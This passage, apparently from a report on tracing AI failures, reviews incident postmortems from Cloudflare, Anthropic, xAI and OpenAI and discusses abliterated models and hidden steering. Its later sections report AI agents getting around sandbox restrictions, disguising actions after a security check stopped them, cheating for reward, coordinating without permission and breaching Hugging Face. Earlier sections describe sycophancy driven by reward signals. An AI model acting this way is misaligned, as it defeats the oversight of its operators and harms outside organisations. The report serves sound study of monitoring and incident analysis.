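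Locating the relevant part of a model can help with editing it, but the benefit varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared where two models appeared to recall facts with where editing worked best. The correlation was 0.98 in one model and 0.33 in the other. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) used human corrections to repair AI agents' failures. On a Qwen model, training only the located layers worked nearly as well as ordinary fine-tuning while using about a fifth as many trainable weights. But results across five model families were mixed, and both rules proposed to predict where this would work failed when tested on other families.

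*Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) compared ways to forecast whether an edit would change its target without damaging related facts. Static evidence about location was a weak predictor. The response to a weak version of the edit was a much better one, scoring 0.80 to 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Low-strength trials therefore seem useful to operators, since they take little compute and do not require anyone to understand the model first.

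### Edits in models that people use

Few uses of activation edits in commercial products are documented, and the clearest case lasted less than two days. In the system card for Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026, Anthropic announced hidden safeguards against using the model to develop competing frontier models. According to the passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, these would limit the model's effectiveness through "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning", the last of which trains a small set of added weights. Anthropic would not notify users or switch them to another model. It expected the safeguards to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

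After an angry reaction, Anthropic withdrew the plan within 48 hours, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Flagged requests now go visibly to Claude Opus 4.8. The announcement listed steering as one of several methods, so it does not show that any user received a steered reply.

The hidden version would have been very hard to trace from outside. A programmer who got poor code could not have told whether the cause was an altered prompt, a steering vector, added weights or an ordinary mistake by the model. Anthropic could have replayed the request with each safeguard off, but its customers could not. With the visible fallback, customers at least know that a safeguard fired.

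Edits that remove safeguards are much easier to find. Harabor and colleagues counted more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, with "abliterated" in their names. Their makers removed the refusal direction so that the models would agree to almost anything, and users have downloaded some millions of times. Unlike a steering vector, this change is in the weights, so there is no *α* to set to zero.

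Harabor and colleagues worried that someone could hide a backdoor, a behaviour that a secret trigger sets off, in an abliterated model, whose weights have been edited to remove refusals. They tried to switch off known backdoors in 16 models by steering. Steering with a direction built from general questions worked no better than steering with random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who knew the trigger would already have found the backdoor. Someone who has downloaded an abliterated model can come closest to replaying a failure without the edit by running the same prompt through the original model. That would show whether the modified weights caused the failure, but not whether the missing refusals or some other change was responsible.

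## Incident reports where the fault lay outside the model

Experimenters usually know which part they changed, but an operator whose product misbehaves may have only complaints to go on and must first decide whether anything is wrong. In four incidents between July 2025 and April 2026, companies concluded that the fault lay in the software, settings or instructions around a model, not in its weights. These parts have boundaries and can be switched off, but some of the faults still took weeks to trace.

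### A crash that looked like an attack

Cloudflare carries traffic for other companies' websites and screens it on the way. One of its screens, Bot Management, resembles the charity's filters. A machine-learning model scores every request for signs that it came from a program, and each customer decides which scores to block. The model relies on a file that lists the traits, or features, it should consider. Cloudflare sends a new copy of this file to its entire network every few minutes because operators of malicious bots change their methods quickly.

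On 18 November 2025, websites that depend on Cloudflare began to show error pages. Cloudflare (2025) published its explanation the same day. At 11:05 UTC, engineers had changed the permissions on a database, and a query that built a feature file began to return duplicate entries. The file normally held about 60 features but now held more than 200, which exceeded a limit in the software that read it and made that software crash.

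Staff first noticed trouble in a storage service that depended on the crashed software, so they tried to relieve it by redirecting traffic and limiting accounts. Some suspected an attack because errors surged, disappeared and surged again, which is unusual for an internal fault, and because Cloudflare's status page, which runs entirely on other companies' equipment, went down too. The status page outage turned out to be a coincidence. The errors came and went because engineers had updated only some of the database machines. Every five minutes the network received either a good file or a bad one, depending on which machine had run the query.

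An automated test detected the failure at 11:31. At 13:05, before staff knew the cause, they reduced the damage by moving two services onto an older version of the crashing software. By 13:37 they were confident that the feature file had triggered the failure, so locating the fault took about two hours. They confirmed the diagnosis at 14:24 by restoring an older copy of the file and watching the service recover, and most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30.

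Outsiders could see roughly where the problem was. ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services, found that the affected sites were returning an error code that means a server failed to process a request, not that the network connection was broken. This narrowed the search within minutes but did not rule out an attack, since an overloaded server can return similar errors.

Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of the software to a new one, and the two versions reacted differently to the same bad file. The new version crashed, while the old one kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers on the old version who blocked bots by score therefore turned away many real visitors, while those without such rules noticed nothing.

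The crash did more damage, but it also produced an error message that pointed to the failing code. On the old version, a shop owner might have seen a drop in visitors but no error. The best evidence was the scores themselves, because a filter that gives every request the same score is almost certainly broken. The charity could set an alarm so that somebody investigates if its input filter gives every message in an hour the same score, even if the software reports no problem.

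Cloudflare promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks customer input, add more kill switches, and stop error reports from overloading its machines. During the outage, debugging tools that add information to every unexpected error used so much processing power that they slowed the network.

### Three bugs behind one complaint

In August 2025, users of Claude began to complain that its answers had got worse. Cloudflare's customers could be sure that something had failed, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from normal variation in feedback. By the end of the month they were frequent and persistent enough for the company to investigate. In Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), Sam McAllister describes three separate bugs in the software and settings that the company uses to run its models.

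The first bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, which Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming version that could read much longer texts. It began on 5 August and affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made it much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of requests went to the wrong servers. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that a user who reached a wrong server would probably reach it again with the next message, so some users were affected repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

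The second bug was a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's specialized AI chips. From 25 August, some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of a reply, and some code contained obvious errors. Anthropic reversed the setting on 2 September. This bug was the easiest of the three to recognize, because a model that is working correctly almost never puts a Thai greeting into an English answer. Anthropic now tests for unexpected characters before it releases a change.

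The third bug had been dormant, perhaps for months. It affected the software that picks each token from the more likely candidates. In December 2024 Anthropic found that this software sometimes dropped the most likely token when it ran on TPUs, and engineers added a workaround. They found an explanation in August 2025. Some operations stored numbers in 16 bits and others in 32, so they could rank different tokens as most likely. The engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed.

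The workaround had also been hiding a different bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together. When Anthropic removed the workaround, it unintentionally performed an ablation. The result was easy to misread because the change that exposed the failure had correctly fixed something else.

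Replaying a stored conversation would not have reliably exposed this bug, because the same prompt could fail once and work the next time. The result depended on which operations ran before and after the shortcut, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. The engineers eventually wrote a short program that isolated the faulty operation. Anthropic notes that this program gave correct results on ordinary processors, which suggested that the fault was in the compiler, the software that translates code into instructions for the TPU. Anthropic replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, which was slightly less efficient, and worked with the compiler's engineers to fix the bug in the compiler itself.

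Each bug had its own symptoms, which appeared at different rates on different types of server, so the complaints did not suggest any one cause. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect them with that day's change in traffic. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited when engineers could read users' conversations, so they could not always examine the replies users complained about.

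Anthropic revised its public diagnosis over several days. On 9 September, its status page notice *Model output quality* (2025) listed two resolved bugs and mentioned continuing reports about another model, Opus 4.1. Three days later, the company added Opus 3 to the models affected by one of the bugs. The postmortem of 17 September listed three bugs, including the wrong TPU setting, which had affected Opus 4.1 for a few days in August. Anthropic had reversed that setting a week before the 9 September notice, but the notice didn't mention it. The company also reversed the change that caused the third bug on Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it could not reproduce the bug there.

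A customer like the charity would have had little chance of finding the first bug in its early weeks. If the customer had sent 100 separate test questions to Sonnet 4 each day, there would have been a 45 per cent chance each day that none reached a wrong server, and a question that did might still have received a decent answer. The other two bugs would have been easier to trace because they did not affect the copies of Claude that Amazon and Google sell. A customer could have sent the same questions to Anthropic and to Amazon, and worse answers from Anthropic alone would have suggested a fault in how it was running the model rather than in the weights.

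InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests (small automatic checks of individual functions) and noted that Anthropic's planned improvements relied mainly on more evaluations. His criticism matters for localization because an evaluation of the whole model can show that answers have got worse, but a failed unit test also shows which function failed. A unit test might still have missed the compiler bug, since the faulty shortcut worked under many conditions. Anthropic promised to run its evaluations continuously on the servers that customers use, where they would have a better chance of catching a routing error.

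### Three changes to a programming tool

Six months later, in March 2026, users began to report that Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that the complaints again looked like normal variation at first, and that neither internal use nor evaluations initially reproduced the problem. The company could immediately confirm that the underlying service was unaffected, which narrowed the search to the parts of the product built around it.

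The first cause was a deliberate decision. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before answering, because long pauses made the program look frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits. When users complained, Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April Anthropic restored the old one. Nothing had malfunctioned, so a search for a broken component would have missed this cause.

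The second cause was a bug. From 26 March, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour away, but it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn of the session. The model continued working with less and less of the reasoning behind its earlier choices, so users found it forgetful and repetitive. The bug also made the service reprocess more text, which probably explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Someone sorting complaints by symptom could easily have treated the forgetfulness and the usage limits as unrelated faults.

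Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm this bug. The code had passed human and automated reviews as well as several kinds of test, and the bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to find. One ran only on the company's internal servers, and the other, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most sessions. Staff were therefore testing a version of the product that mostly worked, unlike the one customers used. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April and said that more of its staff would use exactly the same version as the public.

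Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automatic code reviewer to see whether it could have caught the bug. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could also read the other code repositories involved, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. The bug arose where three parts of the system met, and a reviewer who saw only one of them had little chance of noticing it.

The third cause was a line in Claude Code's system prompt. Anthropic added it on 16 April, when it released Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. The line limited the text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of tests had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. In one of these, the length limit lowered scores by 3 per cent for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the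 line on 20 April.

This localized the fault to two sentences of a long prompt and needed no access to the weights. The evidence is weaker than it may appear, because when engineers test many lines on many evaluations, a few drops of 3 per cent are likely to occur by chance, and Anthropic did not publish a margin of error. The drop appeared in two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Anthropic also says that the line caused the drop in combination with other changes to the prompt, so undoing one of those might have worked too.

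Users experienced these changes as one long, uneven decline. The first two overlapped for 12 days and affected different groups of people. When Anthropic restored the old reasoning setting on 7 April, the bug that deleted reasoning was still active, so anyone who judged the repair by whether complaints stopped would have concluded that the setting was not a cause. The length limit took effect six days after the second repair, and could easily have looked like the same problem returning. Anthropic now plans to release such changes gradually and, whenever it changes the prompt, to test the effect of each line.

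### Was Grok's model really sound?

xAI also used ablation to trace a failure to particular instructions, but its conclusion was more controversial. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, answers posts publicly on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI paused its replies that evening.

xAI's explanation changed during the week. The Grok account first mentioned improving the model's training. On 9 July Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which put part of the blame on users. According to PC Gamer, he later called the problem "a system prompt regression". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the fuller account that xAI published at the end of the week. xAI said that an update on the night of 7 July had restored discarded instructions,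 which stayed live for 16 hours.

xAI ran what it described as multiple ablations and experiments to find out which instructions mattered. It identified three: not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. Together, xAI said, these led Grok to repeat the views of whoever it was talking to, including hateful ones. The company removed the old code, reorganized the system and published the new system prompt. It had noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July, so it located the instructions within four days.

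xAI also said that the update was "independent of the underlying language model", in a passage quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The update may well have been, but the failure is another matter. If the hateful replies stopped when xAI removed the three passages, then the passages were necessary for the failure. The same passages might have been harmless in a different model, in which case this was an interaction failure and the weights contributed to it.

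Several people doubted that instructions alone could have caused this. In *No, Grok, No*, written before xAI's full account, Zvi Mowshowitz discussed a line that people had already found in Grok's prompt. He was very confident that adding it to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused anything similar, and he thought fine-tuning was the most likely explanation. He also quoted an observer who pointed to a much larger prompt change two days earlier, which had removed warnings to be cautious about posts on X. Some of the replies that Mowshowitz collected, about Jewish executives in Hollywood, seem to date from the weekend before the faulty update, in which case the update cannot have caused them.

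The historian Angus Johnston called the company's explanation "easily falsified", as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre notes. Grok had produced some of its Nazi references without any prompting, which weakens the claim that it was only echoing users. On the day xAI's account appeared, Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (reproduced in Maginative, 2025). His post is hard to reconcile with the claim that the model had nothing to do with the problem.

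There is also evidence on xAI's side. Mowshowitz noted that, according to all reports, the private version of Grok had not behaved this way. If both versions used the same weights, the difference must have come from their instructions or from the posts the public version was reading. But the weights may have differed. According to Futurism, a person who had worked closely with Grok models told The Information that the underlying model was probably fine, but that the version on X seemed to lack controls that developers usually add after pre-training.

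xAI could have settled much of this with four tests: the July model and an earlier one, each with and without the three passages. If both models turned hateful with the passages and neither did without them, the company's account would look good. If only the July model did, something in its training had made it vulnerable. Published results would have let outsiders check the conclusion, but xAI's statement named the lines and gave no figures.

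The answer affects what xAI should repair. The passages are fairly mild, and many companies ask their chatbots to be engaging and to match a user's tone. If such instructions can turn a model into an admirer of Hitler, other mild instructions might do so too, and deleting these three removes only the known trigger. Within days the newer Grok 4 was also calling itself "MechaHitler", for a different reason. Willison recounts that Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found the viral jokes about the earlier incident. xAI changed the prompt again. The first diagnosis could still be right, but the first repair left other causes of the same behavior in place.

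### How long the faults lasted

The table lists how long each fault affected users, from its start until the main repair or, for Grok, until xAI disabled the chatbot.

| Fault | What users noticed | Time live |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's feature file | Error pages, or blocked visitors | 3 hours |
| Grok's old instructions | Praise for Hitler | 16 hours |
| Claude Code's length limit | Slightly worse code | 4 days |
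| Claude's TPU setting | Stray foreign characters, broken code | 8 days |
| Claude's token shortcut | Occasional poor answers | About 10 days on one model, over two weeks on another |
| Claude Code's deleted reasoning | Forgetfulness and repetition | 15 days |
| Claude's routing | Worse answers for some users | 30 days |
| Claude Code's reasoning setting | Less capable answers | 34 days |

All eight faults lay in things that engineers could replace or switch off, so that property cannot explain why some lasted a hundred times longer than others. The visibility of the symptoms explains more of the difference. People could tell that a website was down or that a chatbot was praising Hitler without running an evaluation. The length limit is a partial exception, because it lasted only four days even though its effect was small. But Anthropic was already investigating complaints when the limit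 was added, and was removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did.

User complaints prompted both of Anthropic's investigations, and relying on people to notice faults was common in the early years of commercial generative AI. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan et al., 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. Engineers or customers, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7 per cent in other cloud services. The monitors also had a higher false alarm rate in generative AI services, at 11.0 per cent compared with 3.8 per cent.

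This was partly because the services were new. Almost half were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from ones built for other services. Monitors also tend to measure things like the share of requests that fail. A request that returns a bad answer does not count as a failure, so somebody has to read the answer to notice the problem.

Incidents in generative AI services took about 70 per cent longer to mitigate than those in other services, averaging 1.12 time units compared with 0.65. Microsoft does not disclose how long a unit is. The gap held for every type of repair. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the difficulty of finding causes, because faulty hardware, a wrong setting, a bug or a customer's misuse can all lead to similar bad output.

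Time to mitigate is an imperfect measure of localizability because it measures the time until the harm stops, whether or not anyone knows the cause. About a fifth of the serious incidents ended when the service recovered by itself. Bugs in code caused 21.5 per cent of the incidents, but engineers ended only 7.6 per cent of the incidents by changing code. Under time pressure, they preferred quicker fixes, such as rolling back to an earlier version.

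Of the causes that engineers identified, infrastructure problems accounted for 27.2 per cent, configuration for 24.5, customer misuse for 14.1, operator mistakes for 12.7, and bugs in code for the rest. No category covers defects in a model's weights. Such defects may rarely have caused a serious incident on a cloud service, people may not have reported them as incidents, or the engineers who ran the service may have had no way to trace them.

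A malfunctioning content filter was the main symptom in 3.8 per cent of the serious incidents, but bugs in filter code caused only 2.2 per cent. At least some of the malfunctions therefore had a different cause, such as a wrong setting or a failure in another part of the service.

### Which incidents get a report

Companies choose which incidents to explain in public, and these four were hard to keep quiet. Cloudflare called its outage the worst since 2019, Grok's posts were visible to everyone on X, and Claude's users had been complaining for weeks. Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that it doesn't usually share so much technical detail about its infrastructure, but that the scope and complexity of the bugs justified it. Failures that were smaller or that only a few customers noticed are probably missing from the public record.

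Companies are also more likely to publish a report when they have found the cause, because they can explain what went wrong and how they fixed it. A company that has not found the cause would have to admit that its product got worse for reasons it does not understand, and it may prefer to say nothing. Companies may also be more comfortable blaming a server than the model they sell.

The resulting bias could be large. Suppose an AI company has 100 serious failures, 50 caused by surrounding software and 50 by training. If its engineers locate 80 per cent of the software faults and 20 per cent of the training faults, and the company reports only the faults it has located, it will publish 40 reports about software and 10 about training. A reader would conclude that software causes four in five failures, when the true share is half, and that the company always finds the cause, when it fails half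 the time.

Microsoft's internal records avoid part of this problem, because its engineers log incidents whether or not the company discusses them publicly. The figures on who reported incidents and how long mitigation took come from this broad collection. To analyze causes, however, Chen and colleagues kept only severe incidents with a detailed explanation of the root cause. This was reasonable, since an unknown cause can't be classified. But it means their percentages for causes cover only explained incidents, and the causes of unexplained ones may be quite different.

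A company could correct much of this bias by publishing a yearly count of all its serious incidents, including how many it never explained and how long it spent on each incident. It would not need to reveal anything about its infrastructure. Readers could then compare the share of failures the company traced with the share it stopped without explaining.

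## Incident reports where training shaped the failure

Anthropic and xAI could test a suspect line in a system prompt by deleting it, but testing a suspect part of a model's training requires retraining the model without it, which is slow and expensive. OpenAI has published accounts of four failures that training contributed to, and only one account includes a result from retraining.

### An update that flattered its users

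On Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, which removed much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

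OpenAI did all this before it understood the cause. The behaviour had appeared with the update and the old weights were still available, so tracing the failure to the update was enough for a rollback. Deciding what to do next required a more specific location, because the update combined several changes and OpenAI presumably wanted to keep some of them.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a fuller account on 2 May, OpenAI explained that it tests many small adjustments to training separately and then combines them into one model. The GPT‑4o update included new ways of using user feedback, saved memories and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company's "early assessment" was that together they may have caused the sycophancy.

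The main suspected cause was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI trains on several reward signals at once, and it believes the changes together weakened the primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the primary signal scores a candid reply 0.3 points above a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering reply 0.2 points higher. The candid reply still wins by 0.1 if only one new signal is added, but if both are added, the flattering reply wins by 0.1 and training begins to push the model toward flattery. An engineer who tested the new signals one at a time would see the candid reply win both times and approve both signals.

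OpenAI could have tested whether something like this happened by training a model on each combination of the changes and measuring how sycophantic it was. The company has not reported doing so. It was also unsure how memory affected sycophancy, having seen memory make it worse in some cases but not in general.

OpenAI also tested the combined model, so testing the changes separately doesn't fully explain why the fault got through. None of its release tests measured sycophancy. The new version did well in an A/B test with a small number of users. But such tests count thumbs-ups among their measures, so the test probably had the same weakness as the reward signal, and a model trained to earn thumbs-ups was likely to pass.

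Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI later called its decision to launch anyway "the wrong call". The company says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarizes a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic, and that managers approved it because users came back more often. If that is right, people had detected the fault before release, and the failure lay in how the company responded to their warning.

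The Decoder also reports that the restored version had its own sycophancy problems. If so, the rollback removed what the update added but left an older fault in place. OpenAI's fixes included adding sycophancy tests to the release process and letting concerns about behaviour block a launch. These should help catch future sycophantic models, whatever causes the sycophancy.

OpenAI has since described a way to look for misbehaviour that nobody has written a test for. AI judges examine past conversations in which the user's mood worsened and check whether ChatGPT did something to cause it. This could find many kinds of fault, but it might well have missed this one, since people tend to enjoy flattery.

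### Where the goblins came from

OpenAI got much further in investigating a less serious fault. Its models had begun to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors, and its report *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit through several generations.

In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and staff looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch of GPT-5.1, and its use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent, but nobody was especially alarmed.

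Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time staff noticed that they clustered under "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy instructed the model to be playful. It accounted for 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin", making the word about 78 times as common per response under Nerdy as elsewhere.

This still left two suspects, the Nerdy system prompt and the training that taught models to follow it. A prompt that asks for playful language would probably draw some whimsy out of any model. But goblins had increased from one model to the next, which suggested that training was amplifying them. OpenAI had kept outputs from its training runs, so it could compare those that mentioned goblins or gremlins with others written for the same task. (Comparing within a task matters because a reply about a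 fantasy game may have good reason to mention a goblin.)

The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to the outputs with creature words in 76.2 per cent of the audited datasets, while a signal unaffected by such words should have done so in roughly half. OpenAI does not report how many datasets it audited or how large the difference in scores was, so it is hard to judge how strongly the signal favoured creature words.

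The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the mentions of goblins occurred without it. OpenAI found that during training, mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. The habit had apparently spread to replies without the prompt. It could also pass from one stage of training to another, because OpenAI reuses some of its models' outputs as example replies for fine-tuning. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

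OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and creature mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. The retirement was in effect an ablation, and the result fits the diagnosis. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. Retiring the personality could not remove a behavior that training had already put into another model's weights.

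For later training, OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered out data containing creature words. For GPT-5.5, it had to rely on an instruction in Codex, its programming tool. The instruction, which Willison (2026) reproduces, forbids the model to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so users can test what behavior it suppresses.

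### Why this fault was easier to trace

A word is easy to count, and OpenAI used the same count to compare successive models, different personalities, and early and late training. Flattery has no such marker, so somebody has to judge every reply, and the judge may be wrong. Likewise, if the charity's model started adding calorie figures to recipes, a short program could count them, but if the model slowly became more approving of weight loss, the charity would need a carefully tested judge to notice.

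The personalities helped because they divided the traffic into groups that OpenAI could compare. The comparison was imperfect because users chose Nerdy themselves, but the stored training outputs made up for this. OpenAI could also score those outputs with each reward signal separately, because a reward signal, unlike the habit it produced, is a component in the strict sense. The sycophantic update, by contrast, reached everyone within two days, which left few groups to compare.

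Goblins were in the first count only because one researcher had happened to notice them. A reward that favours creature words may also have favoured other mannerisms that nobody thought to count, and filtering goblins out of the data would leave those in.

The diagnosis rests on comparisons rather than an experiment, because OpenAI did not report training one model with the Nerdy reward and another without it. Still, the clustering, the reward scores and the spread during training all point to the same cause, which makes this the best-supported training diagnosis of the four. Researchers who trace behaviour to training data in the laboratory usually check their answer by retraining, and the goblin behaviour would be unusually easy to check this way.

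### A long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that emerged only over a long series of actions, whereas each goblin was visible in a single answer. The failures involved an internal model that was designed to work by itself for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, staff saw it do things their tests had not covered, and they suspended access.

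In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post them on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour getting around a restriction on outside access, where earlier models had given up. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. When a security check stopped it, it disguised what it was doing and continued.

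OpenAI attributes the failure to two safeguards. Its tests were suited to shorter tasks, and its controls evaluated each action separately, so they could approve every step of a sequence that nobody would have approved as a whole. The same problem occurred with the charity's five-message diet plan, and OpenAI chose much the same remedy, a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session.

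OpenAI also blames the model's persistence and its tendency to forget instructions in long sessions. When the company trained the model to remember instructions better, it stayed within its limits for longer. This is the only retraining result in the four accounts, and it suggests that forgetting was part of the cause. Forgetting can't be the whole cause, because in the second case the model wrote openly that it was working around the security check.

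OpenAI tested the new monitoring by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before, and the company judged every action they missed to be low severity. It gave no figures. It noted that a replay may not reproduce the original misconduct, because the model's choices vary and engineers could not rebuild each situation exactly.

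One of the misses deserves a harsher grade than it got, because what the model attempted was serious. It tried to kill every process it had permission to kill on the machine, and did no damage only because the command timed out.

OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the next several weeks. On 20 July 2026, the day OpenAI published this account, its security staff found evidence that other OpenAI agents, running without these safeguards, had broken into another company.

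### The Hugging Face breach

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit flaws in software. They were not supposed to have internet access or contact with one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found ways around both restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

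OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, examine the agents' records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, attribute about 95 per cent of the agents involved to the internal model and about 5 per cent to the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Roughly 1,200 agents used an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

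The company had several earlier chances to notice. The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advise that they need not stop it |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of a shared internal service, and take it offline |
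| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity starts a new investigation at OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the breach |

The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand what the contact between agents meant. OpenAI's two accounts of 26 August differ slightly on how much this mattered. In a passage of the technical report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its accompanying blog post uses "should have".

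### What OpenAI blames in the models

OpenAI identifies four patterns: cheating on tasks to earn reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents.

The best evidence comes from the impossible tasks. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Similar clustering pointed to the Nerdy personality, but here it may show only what triggered the failure, as with the charity's recipe lookup. An impossible task gives an agent a reason to cheat, but a sound agent would report that it was stuck. Some agents read the message board and declined to take part.

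OpenAI then looked for the origin of the conduct in the records of a training run that had contributed to the internal model. It found that improper probing of the surrounding systems and the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication both became more common as training went on. Some of this conduct had earned reward, which would have made it more likely in future. The company writes that this "may have contributed". That wording seems fair, because a rise during training shows when the conduct grew but not how much of the later attack it explains. No outsider has checked these findings, since Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to investigate training.

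If OpenAI is right, its repair in early July came too late in the same way that retiring Nerdy did. Rebuilding the shared service wiped the message board, but the internal model had trained while the board existed, and its agents created another within days.

### What OpenAI blames in the safeguards

OpenAI had switched off its usual protections for the test to measure what the models could do without them. It had also left off its chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated this monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest and had not applied it to every run in which models used tools.

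After the incident, the company tested what some of these safeguards would have done. The instructions and software that surround its models in ordinary products could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged many of the dangerous ones. The current chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

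These results are the closest thing to ablations in the case, and they suggest that the missing safeguards were very important. They probably overstate the monitors' effectiveness somewhat, because OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve their recognition of this sort of conduct. The company also does not name the model behind the hundredfold figure. It had stopped running the internal model on 25 July, and it told Wijk and colleagues that its own researchers could not use that model either. Withdrawing the model was a sensible precaution, but it also prevented investigators from replaying the failure with the model that had caused most of it.

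### Can anyone name the faulty component?

The technical report attributes the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. That describes an interaction failure. The breach was also a missed block, because several safeguards and procedures should have stopped it, but each failed or was absent. The faulty parts therefore include the model, the barrier around the test, the monitoring and the process for escalating warnings.

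The charity could have prevented its missed block by repairing any one layer. It is less certain that a single repair would have been enough at OpenAI. On 27 June, staff had an alert, traced it to the right test and let the test continue. Better monitoring might only have produced another alert that didn't lead staff to stop the test, so OpenAI probably had to repair both the monitoring and the escalation.

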